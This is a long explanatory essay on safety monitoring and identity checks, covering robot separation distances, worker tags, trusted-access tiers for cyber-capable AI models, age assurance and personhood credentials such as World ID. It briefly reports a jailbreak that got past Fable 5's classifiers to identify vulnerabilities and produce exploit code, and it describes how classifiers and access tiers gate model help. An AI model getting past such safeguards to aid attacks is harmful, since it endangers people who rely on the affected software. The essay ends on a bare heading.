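A factory robot usually needs much less information about a person than a driver-monitoring system does, because it can avoid hitting someone without detecting whether they are paying attention. The traditional solution is a fence. Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with scanners or cameras that track the distance to the nearest person, so the robot slows or stops before it can reach them. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, set out the method, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated it.

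The robot must keep at least this far from the person:

*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

The example below assumes that the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and that the robot then needs 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second, or 0.6 seconds from 2 metres per second. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the designer must assume that the person is moving straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The other figures are invented.

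| Term | Meaning | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | Distance the person covers before the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| *S*ᵣ | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| *S*ₛ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| *C* | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| *Z*_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
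| *Z*ᵣ | Error in the robot's position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| ***S*** | **Minimum distance** | **1.21 m** | **2.24 m** |

Doubling the robot's speed adds about a metre to the required distance. At both speeds, the person's walking accounts for at least half the distance. The distance also depends on the sensor, because a scanner near the floor detects only legs, and an arm can reach well ahead of them. If allowing for that reach raises *C* to 0.85 metres, the slower robot has to stay 1.86 metres away.

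This is the least demanding form of continuous monitoring. The formula assumes that the person will walk straight at the robot, so their safety doesn't depend on good behaviour. They also don't need a tag, and a visitor who wanders in gets the same protection as a trained employee.

### Vests and tags

Some workplaces ask workers to wear a transmitter. In many Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves around an area that people enter only to fix a robot or pick up a fallen item. Workers used to mark in the control software where they would be, so that the robots would avoid that area. In 2019 Amazon announced an electronic vest, already in use at more than 25 sites, that lets robots detect the wearer from further away and change their routes. The vest supplements the robots' own obstacle detection.

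No public figures show how many collisions the vest has prevented. The investigative outlet Reveal analysed Amazon's internal injury records for 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injuries were about 50 percent more common in warehouses with robots. It attributed much of the difference to the pace of work, which a vest can't change. Amazon disputed this interpretation.

The case for tags is stronger in coal mines. A continuous mining machine cuts coal with a rotating drum while its operator stands nearby with a remote control, often in a narrow, dark tunnel. The machine generates a magnetic field, and a tag on each miner measures the field's strength to estimate the distance. The system warns a miner who gets too close and stops the machine if they come closer. In 2015 the US Mine Safety and Health Administration required such systems on most of these machines in underground coal mines,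 with a final deadline in 2018. When the machine is moving between places or repositioning, it must stop before it touches a miner.

These machines crushed or struck about 35 miners to death between 1984 and 2014, or roughly one a year. Deaths were so infrequent that the effect of the tags is hard to measure. At that rate, a year without a death would happen by chance about one time in three, and underground coal mining has also shrunk. The argument for the rule therefore rests mainly on how the earlier deaths happened. Many would have been prevented if the machine had stopped in time.

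Tags can fail too. Government researchers found that a dust monitor worn too close to a tag could interfere with it. If the equipment on the machine fails, the rule generally requires the machine to stay still, but the machine can't distinguish a miner without a tag from an empty tunnel. Mine operators must therefore check the tags at the start of each shift. They can do this because, unlike city officials, they know who is present.

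### Discipline, insurance and consent

Workers mainly object that a safety device can be used to discipline them. In 2021 Amazon began putting cameras that film both the road and the driver in its delivery vans. The company reported that accidents fell by 48 percent in a pilot. Drivers told the news outlet Vice that the cameras wrongly flagged them when other cars cut them off or when they checked a mirror, and that these errors cost them bonuses. Supporters reply that a crash can kill people who never agreed to the risk, and that footage can clear a driver who was not at fault. Both points have force, but footage can also be used against drivers, and the employer usually decides when to review it.

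Insurance raises a similar problem for private drivers. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that General Motors (GM) had shared data on customers' braking and speeding with brokers who supplied insurers, and that some drivers' premiums had risen. The data did not come from cabin cameras, but a record of distraction would be at least as useful to an insurer. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed barring GM from sharing such data with consumer reporting agencies for five years.

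Consent alone doesn't settle whether monitoring at work is justified. Some of Amazon's delivery drivers had to sign a consent form for the cameras or lose their jobs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse such a request. An employer can reply that workers must wear hard hats whether or not they consent. That comparison works well for a scanner that stops a robot, but less well for a camera that scores workers and reports on them to their manager.

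One proposed answer is to process everything on the device and store nothing. The EU rule on distraction warnings comes close. The European Commission forbids the system to identify anyone and allows it to keep only the data it needs to function, within a closed loop, so insurers have no record to buy. This probably helps explain why, as n-tv reported, even data-protection advocates were satisfied. But these limits apply only to the warning system, and an employer could still install a second camera, subject to general privacy law.

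Storing nothing would also make crashes harder to investigate. The NTSB could reconstruct the Texas driver's last glances only because the car had saved them, and the agency wants US cars to record more, including every warning to the driver. As a compromise, cars could keep a short recording on board and overwrite it unless there is a crash. Ford's camera module worked roughly like this, but it saved only the last five seconds before impact. The two earlier warnings appeared only in data that the car had sent to Ford. A 30-second recording would have captured both without sending anything to the manufacturer.

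Local processing solves fewer problems for delivery drivers. They still couldn't refuse the camera, and managers who use recordings to coach them would lose any safety benefit from that coaching. Local processing suits factory robots best, because a scanner needs only the current distance and can discard each measurement almost immediately. Vests and tags can work the same way, but if each one transmits its own number, an employer can easily log where every worker goes and how long they stay.

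## The case for checking who is using powerful AI

A driver-monitoring camera can work because a driver reading a text message looks different from one watching the road. Companies that provide powerful AI models often have no such difference to look for, since an attacker and a defender can type the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. They may want to fix the code or break into a system that runs it. A model that can't tell these people apart has to refuse both or help both. Some developers and security officials conclude that the company should find out who is asking.

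### The cost of treating everyone alike

Anthropic leaned towards refusal when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. To make Fable 5 safe for the public, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests for signs of hacking. Anything they flag goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a wide "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged that this could divert some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

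When a classifier blocks a defender, it may harm everyone who relies on the software she protects. OpenAI adds that many other models, including some that anyone can download, will soon have similar abilities, so it wants defenders to have the best tools first.

A simple calculation shows what a check on users could achieve. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and helping an attacker does 5,000 times as much harm as helping a defender does good. Over 1,000 requests, the harm comes to 5,000 units and the benefit to 999, so the company should refuse everyone. Now suppose that only one request in 10,000 from approved users comes from an attacker. Over 10,000 requests, the harm is still 5,000 units but the benefit is 9,999, so the company should help them. In general, if *p* is the attackers' share of requests, *H* the harm and *B* the benefit, helping is worthwhile when *pH*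 is less than (1 − *p*)*B*. (The figures are invented.)

Checking a passport does little by itself to lower *p*, because attackers have passports too. The check may deter some of them, and it makes it harder for someone the company has banned to return with a new email address. To lower *p* further, the company needs evidence of what the person does for a living. Both OpenAI and Anthropic ask for this evidence before they unlock their most permissive tools.

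### What OpenAI's tiers unlock

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. In April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic was more restrictive at the time, giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations.

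In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed that the response to a request depended on the user's tier. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. For a user with trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the attack against a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for the top tier, ran it and broke into the test server. OpenAI said it had trained this model mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable, so at that stage users who moved up a tier mainly gained permission to do more.

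The programme now belongs to Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these tiers:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can have it** | Any user | Approved adults and organisations | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions |
| **Intended work** | Secure code review, threat modelling, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
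| **General models that refuse less** | None | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Those models, plus GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 models and the GPT-6.2 models |
| **Specialised models** | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

An individual applicant must pass a government ID check and "know your customer" checks like those banks use. OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Persona, an identity-verification company, runs the process. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the defensive work they plan to do. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval, and approved users still have some requests refused.

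In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises clear, objective criteria. But its help pages show that much discretion remains. If someone fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue users and invited them to reapply, with no guarantee of success.

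### Stolen accounts and unseen use

An identity check also can't show who is using an account now, which is the same weakness that advocates of driver monitoring see in a driving licence. A thief who takes over a verified account gets its permissions. OpenAI's response is to require a hardware key, a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone to log in. OpenAI first set the deadline for 1 September 2026, but its help page gives individual users until 1 October.

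The key holds a secret code that never leaves it. At login, the key uses the code to sign a one-off challenge from OpenAI, so a fake login page can't collect a password to reuse later. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Users must also turn on OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, which disables passwords and recovery by email. Someone who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may permanently lose the account. A successful login shows only that the person has the key, which its owner could have lent to a colleague.

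OpenAI therefore also wants to see what approved people do. Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means OpenAI doesn't store their prompts and answers, but Daybreak approval doesn't include this by default. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit such "no-visibility" uses of its permissive models, especially through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user and the purpose. Approved customers can't resell their access or build it into products for others. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests must come from internet addresses on an approved list. Trusted access combines an identity check with continuous monitoring, and the requirements are strictest for people using the most permissive tools.

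Anthropic has reached a similar arrangement. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as malware analysis and is open to individuals, who need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test defences by attacking them, with up to 75 users each. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show that it has been in business for a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client.
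- **Specialized Access** is for tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Anthropic normally requires data retention in all three, though some organisations have exemptions.

### Anthropic's identity checks for ordinary users

Ordinary users can face checks too. In April 2026, two months before the US government restricted access to Fable 5, Anthropic began asking some users of its chatbot, Claude, for identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures.

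The user photographs an identity document and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona runs these checks as well, and they usually take less than five minutes.

| Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|
| Passport | Photocopy, scan or screenshot |
| Driving licence, or state or provincial identity card | Digital or mobile ID, including a mobile driving licence |
| National identity card | Student card, employee badge or bank card |
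| | Temporary paper ID |

Persona holds the document and selfie on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic can look at them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them to its own systems or use them to train models. Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic sets the deadline for deletion but doesn't give it on its help page.

The checks drew wide attention in June, when Anthropic added them to its privacy policy, effective 8 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the policy covers facial geometry templates, measurements of a face that some state laws may treat as biometric data. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, replied to critics that the change applied only to a "small subset of users". He said that Anthropic had flagged these people's accounts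 but not banned them, and that the check gave them a way to appeal, the Miami Herald reported.

This account is narrower than the help page's, since a routine check or an attempt to use a restricted feature need not involve suspicion. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same system. "Small" is also hard to assess without a number, and Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* pointed out that the policy didn't define the "certain circumstances" that would prompt a check.

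### How a chatbot decides who is a child

Age assurance means establishing or estimating whether a user is over a given age, and a company can do it without knowing who the person is. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company starts by estimating age from signals such as the general topics someone discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had the account. If the system predicts that the user may be under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth when signing up. The teen version restricts graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things.

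An adult whom the system wrongly flags as a minor can keep using the teen version or verify their age through Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It compares the selfie with the ID photo and deletes both within seven days. OpenAI never receives the images, but it does receive a date of birth or an estimated age, although it only needs to know whether the user is an adult. OpenAI stops predicting an adult's age once they have verified it, so a user who objects to having their behaviour analysed for this purpose can end the analysis by showing Persona their face or ID.

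Being wrongly flagged as a child has worse consequences on Claude than on ChatGPT, because Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude's consumer service. A ChatGPT user would keep the account with some restrictions. Seamus (2026) said Anthropic paused his Claude account because it thought he was a child, in *Help with age verification*, a post on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products. The face check repeatedly failed to recognise him, and he had 28 days to pass it or permanently lose his saved chats.

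Both companies are responding partly to the law. The *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, found that a growing number of jurisdictions were considering or adopting age-assurance requirements. So far these laws have mostly concerned social media, but chatbots are an obvious next target. Some US states now require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result with app developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the company uses this information to keep minors out of its mobile app. Anthropic can't correct a wrong age, so the user must ask Apple or Google to do it.

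### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. That evening, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

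The order took effect immediately. Anthropic later explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it had to exclude everyone to be sure of excluding foreigners. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict the most advanced AI models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for vetting such models before release.

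According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

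Anthropic complied but objected. It said that no company could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The government's first concession was a form of trusted access. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI said at the administration's request it would initially offer its new GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

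The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Neither the safeguards nor the promises, as Anthropic described them, included a check on users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it remained unclear what the company had changed to address the Commerce Department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

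### Two readings of the shutdown

Supporters of identity checks can argue that better checks would have kept Fable 5 open to many people. If Anthropic had known which users were American, it could have continued to serve them and cut off only the others. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to evaluate users' nationality.

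Such a check would have to go much further than the one Anthropic introduced in April and cover almost every user. Many of the documents that Persona accepts also wouldn't prove citizenship. In most states, a driving licence doesn't show citizenship, and foreigners on a visa can get one, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* pointed out. Companies also build Claude into their own products, so Anthropic may not know who the final user is.

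Critics, however, argue from the same facts that a working nationality check would have made the order easy to carry out. In June, Gizmodo reported speculation that Anthropic might satisfy the government by admitting only people who could prove US citizenship. Anthropic said that its identity checks were unrelated to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and its plans for the checks predated the directive. But a government can use such a check whatever the company's reason for building it. The shutdown also hurt American customers and a major American company, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. An order that affected only foreigners might have lasted longer, though a single case can't show this.

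The critics have the stronger argument when the danger is a jailbreak. In the earlier calculation, a check helps only if it lowers the attackers' share among the people who pass. Citizenship is weak evidence of whether someone is an attacker, since an American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign one. A government worried about foreign intelligence services might still want to exclude foreigners, but by Anthropic's account the letter gave no such reason, and a new classifier dealt with the reported technique.

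How easily a company could later sort its users by nationality depends largely on what it keeps after a check. If it records only that a user is an adult or an approved defender, it would have to ask everyone again. If its contractor holds images of their passports, their nationalities are already on file, at least until the contractor deletes the images.

Location already affects who gets the most permissive cybersecurity tools. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. When Anthropic decides whether to admit an organisation, it considers the organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic also says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible for Specialized Access, in the United States and abroad.

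## The case for proving one is a person without saying who

An AI company can keep passports on file to recognise a banned user who returns under another name. Supporters of personhood credentials think the company can recognise such users without learning anyone's name, if each user proves only that they are a real person with no other account there.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case most fully. Its 32 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and MIT. The paper starts from the fact that online deception used to depend on human labour, which limited the number and quality of fake accounts. AI removes that limit because it can produce convincing text, faces and voices, and use websites much as people do, at a falling cost. Anyone can also download a capable model and run it unmonitored.

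Fake accounts did damage even when the software behind them was much cruder than today's. In 2017, bots sent the US communications regulator nearly 18 million comments on its net neutrality decision. In a more recent stunt, Humanity Protocol, a company that sells identity checks, ran four fake Tinder profiles with AI-generated faces and automated replies, each holding more than 100 conversations at once. Over two months they attracted 296 matches, and 40 people turned up for a date, according to Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol pivots from Proof-of-Personhood but sticks with palm biometrics*.

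Adler and colleagues find fault with all the usual defences. AI can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, and when a bot gets stuck, its operator can pay a person a fraction of a cent to solve one. Account fees exclude poorer users and don't deter profitable fraud. Phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to get in bulk. Software that detects AI-generated text doesn't catch fake accounts that only repost what real people wrote. A selfie with a driving licence reveals far more than most websites need, and AI can forge that too.

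They build their alternative on two things AI can't do, which are to turn up in the physical world as a person and to break well-designed cryptography. An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks the person once by a method with some offline component. After that, the person uses cryptography to prove that they passed. Such a system has to meet two requirements:

- **Credential limit.** The issuer gives each person at most one credential. Credentials also expire, or the issuer periodically checks that the original holder still has them.
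- **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** The person has a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

With such a credential, a website could limit each person to one account, or three, and make a ban last. A dating fraudster with one profile will find fewer victims than one with a thousand. The credential can't make its holder honest, and the holder could still let an AI run their account. The same proof could also show that an AI agent is acting for a real person.

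### Why a network can't count its own members

The credential limit is the hard part, for a reason that John Douceur of Microsoft Research proved in 2002. His paper *The Sybil Attack* gave that name to posing as many participants by creating many identities. He was writing about networks of computers that store one another's files, but the same reasoning applies to people's accounts.

A computer that knows strangers only through their messages can test them itself, or accept the word of strangers it has already admitted. Douceur proved four limits on what this can achieve:

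1. **Unequal resources.** If the test is a computing puzzle, an attacker with *ρ* times the power of the weakest genuine member can pass as *ρ* members. A puzzle easy enough for an old phone lets someone with 1,000 times its power create 1,000 identities.
2. **Tests at different times.** If newcomers take the test one after another, a single attacker can take it again and again, without limit.
3. **Vouching.** If a newcomer needs *q* existing members to vouch for them, *q* dishonest members can vouch for as many invented people as they like.
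4. **Uncoordinated vouching.** If *C* honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine can gain *C*/*q* identities, rounded down. With 1,000 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, that is 200.

Idena, a blockchain project, tries to meet the timing condition by having all its members solve puzzles at the same moment. The scarce resource is human attention, since nobody can solve two people's puzzles at once. The method works only as long as software can't solve the puzzles.

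Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible in a large network unless some authority vouches that participants are distinct. That authority may be hidden, as when a system tells computers apart by their internet addresses and so relies on whoever hands out the addresses. A personhood system also needs a source of scarcity outside the network, such as a passport office or the human body. The rest of this section calls that source an anchor.

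### From enrolment to a second account

Once an anchor has established that someone is new, cryptography can take over. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives a compact description in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025). It uses a hash function, *H*, which turns any input into a code that nobody can feasibly turn back. With a few details from Adler and colleagues, it works like this:

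1. The user's phone picks a long random secret, *s*, and computes *H*(*s*). This code is a commitment, because it ties the user to *s* without revealing it.
2. The issuer checks the person against its anchor. If they haven't enrolled before, it signs the commitment and adds it to a public list. An issuer that relies on passports can mark the passport number as used without recording which commitment belongs to it.
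3. When the user joins a service, the phone computes a tag, *t* = *H*(*s*, service name). Cryptographers call this tag a nullifier, and similar codes in digital cash stop people from spending a coin twice.
4. The phone sends *t* with a proof of the statement "I know a secret *s* such that *H*(*s*) is on the list and *H*(*s*, service name) equals *t*."
5. The service checks the proof and looks for *t* in its own records. If the tag is new, it opens an account.

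The proof in step 4 is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A toy example shows how this is possible. Every calculation in it keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Ana's secret is 7, and her public number is 13, the remainder from 2⁷, or 128.

- Ana picks a random number, 4, keeps it to herself and sends 2⁴ = 16.
- The website replies with a random challenge, 3.
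- Ana answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so she can subtract 22 and send 3.
- The website checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both leave 8, so it accepts.

The random 4 hides the 7 in Ana's answer. Someone without the secret can prepare for only one possible challenge, so they would succeed one time in 11 here and almost never in real systems, which use enormous numbers. Proving membership of a list takes more complex mathematics, but the service still learns only that the statement is true.

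Now suppose that Ana and Ben both enrol with the same issuer, and Ben wants two accounts on a forum. (The tags are invented.)

| Attempt | Tag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana joins the forum | 4c9 | New, so the forum admits her |
| Ben joins the forum | 91e | New, so the forum admits him |
| Ben joins a marketplace | 27b | New, so the marketplace admits him |
| Ben tries to join the forum again under another name | 91e | Already used, so the forum refuses him |

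If the forum later bans Ben for spam, it blocks 91e and he can't return with that credential. But if the forum and the marketplace compare records, they can't tell that 91e and 27b belong to the same person. Even with the issuer's list, they would need Ben's secret to connect his commitment to either tag. Services therefore can't share a blacklist, and Ben keeps his marketplace account even though the marketplace would have wanted a warning.

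The privacy has limits. The proof hides Ben only among the people on the list, so he has little privacy if the list has three names. Websites can still track him through his browser, as they do today. Anyone who obtains *s* can compute his tag at every service.

Ben could still cheat by enrolling twice, say with two passports, because he would then have two secrets and the forum would accept an account for each. Cryptography can limit each credential to one account, but preventing a person from getting a second credential depends entirely on the anchor.

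### Four anchors

| Anchor | Who must be trusted | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Government documents** | The states that issue them | Dual citizens can enrol twice, and a state can print papers for people who don't exist |
| **Iris scans** | The scanner's maker, and whoever holds the iris codes | A compromised scanner can create any number of people, and a false match turns away a real one |
| **Social vouching** | The existing members | Someone with two separate circles of friends can enrol twice, and someone who knows no members can't enrol at all |
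| **In-person gatherings** | The organisers at every site | Organisers can invent attendees, and people who can't travel miss out |

Identity documents are the easiest place to start because most people already have one. The chip in a modern passport carries data signed by the state, so a phone can read it and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the signature is valid. *zkID*, an Ethereum project, is working to bring such proofs to the European Union's digital identity wallets. American identity cards are harder to use this way because online checks often rely on a photo or video of the card, which AI can fake. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues.

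Vouching requires neither identity papers nor scanners. In Circles, an existing user vouches for each new one. BrightID members verify one another on group video calls. Proof of Humanity also requires newcomers to pay a deposit and submit a video of themselves, which other people can challenge as fake. These systems can partly get around Douceur's third limit. Fake accounts can vouch for one another freely, but to link one to a genuine member, someone must deceive or recruit a real person. If such links are few, software can look for a large cluster with few connections to the rest of the network and limit how many of its members it accepts. This works less well against someone with enough friends to have a separate group vouch for a second identity, because that identity's links are genuine.

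At an in-person gathering, sometimes called a pseudonym party, everyone in the scheme shows up at the same time, at many sites if necessary, and each person leaves with one token. Nobody can be in two places at once, so the organisers don't need names or biometrics. This is Douceur's simultaneous test with the body as the scarce resource. But an organiser can claim that 500 people came when only 50 did, and organisers have to repeat the gatherings as the tokens expire.

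### World ID, from the Orb to a stored code

The largest system, World (formerly Worldcoin), scans users' irises. Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI, co-founded it, and an affiliated company, Tools for Humanity, makes its scanner, a metal sphere called the Orb. Buterin's *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) describes the original process. The user's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key, and shows the public key to the Orb as a QR code. The Orb photographs the user's eyes, checks that they belong to a living person, and converts the iris pattern into a string of bits. If the string doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the Orb signs it and the user gets a World ID.

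World's method gives similar iris codes for similar images, so the system can count how many bits differ between two codes and treat a small difference as a match. An ordinary hash wouldn't work, because the slightest change in the input changes the hash completely, and no two photographs of an eye are identical.

Each newcomer's code has to be compared with everyone else's, which makes errors add up. If the system wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f*, a newcomer to a system with *n* members faces rejection with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Suppose *f* is one in a billion. With 18 million members, the system would turn away about 1.8 percent of newcomers as duplicates. With a billion members, which is World's goal, it would turn away 63 percent. To keep wrongful rejections to one in 1,000 at that size, *f* would have to be one in a trillion. (These error rates are illustrative,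 not World's.)

World's critics worry more about the data it keeps. When Altman announced the project, the whistleblower Edward Snowden responded, "Don't catalogue eyeballs." Trevor Traina, chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, told Fortune (2026) that the Orb takes a photo "which is then destroyed". Destroying the photo answers only part of the objection, because the system still needs some form of the iris code to recognise the same eye again. In 2023 World kept the codes in a central database, so anyone with access to it could scan a person's eye and find out whether that person had enrolled.

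One remedy is multi-party computation, which Bloemen presented alongside zero-knowledge proofs in *Exploring Proof of Personhood* (2024), a talk at an Ethereum conference. Several organisations each hold a share of the data that looks random by itself. For instance, the number 5 can be split into 83 and 22, which add up to 105, or 5 once the hundreds are dropped. The organisations can compare codes by exchanging calculations on their shares, without any of them seeing a whole code, but users have to trust them not to combine the shares. *BioBind* (2026), a paper on biometric credentials, describes World's current uniqueness check as private.

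World also needs to confirm later that the person holding the phone is the person who enrolled. According to *BioBind*, World's Face Auth feature does this on the phone. A draft design from 2026 would instead send the face images to a sealed section of a cloud server, where software would compare them and sign the result. A zero-knowledge proof would then tie that result to the user's credential and to the service's request. The service would never receive the face images, but the user would have to trust the cloud hardware and the software, whose code outsiders can't inspect.

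### Who uses it in 2026

World's user numbers can be misleading because many people install its app but never visit an Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* drew attention to this gap in April 2025. The January 2025 figure below comes from Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. The February 2026 figures also come from Biometric Update, and the July figures come from Eightco (2026), an investor in World's cryptocurrency.

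| | Verified by an Orb | Everyone who has joined |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10 million | |
| April 2025 | 12.35 million | 26.1 million |
| February 2026 | Over 17 million | Nearly 40 million |
| July 2026 | Over 18 million | Over 39 million |

Growth seems to have slowed. World verified about 7 million people in the 13 months to February 2026, and probably fewer than 2 million in the next five months. Eightco also counts more than 475 million uses of a World ID since the launch three years earlier, or about 26 for each verified person. Some of these uses were presumably to collect the cryptocurrency that World regularly gives verified users.

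World's list of partners is more impressive. World raised $52 million in July to expand across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). A tool called Concert Kit lets artists reserve tickets for verified humans, and the investment firm VanEck is testing an Orb in its office (Axios, 2026, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*). In September, World released free software that helps developers add zero-knowledge proofs to phone apps, for example for age checks (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). It released tools for banks in October (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

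But only about 1.1 million of the 17.9 million people World counted in April were in North America. An American website that required a World ID would turn away almost everyone, so for now the ID makes more sense as an optional badge, which is how Tinder uses it. World offers its app in more than 150 countries, but its strongest credential, Proof of Human, still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

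Humanity Protocol, the best-known biometric rival to World and the company behind the Tinder stunt, has fared badly. It scans palms and says it has issued more than eight million IDs. In 2025 its founder said that up to 88 percent of the network could be bots, according to DL News' *Humanity Protocol token plummets*. In February 2026 the company gave up on proof of personhood and switched to credentials that prove particular facts, such as age or residency. Four months later, a thief used stolen keys to take 447 million of its tokens. According to Rekt's *Humanity Protocol*, changing the system required three of six keys, and a compromised employee laptop reportedly held copies of three.

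The thief took money rather than identities, but someone who stole the keys an issuer uses to sign credentials could create as many fake "people" as they liked. Every zero-knowledge proof made with those people's credentials would be valid.

### Buterin on iris scans

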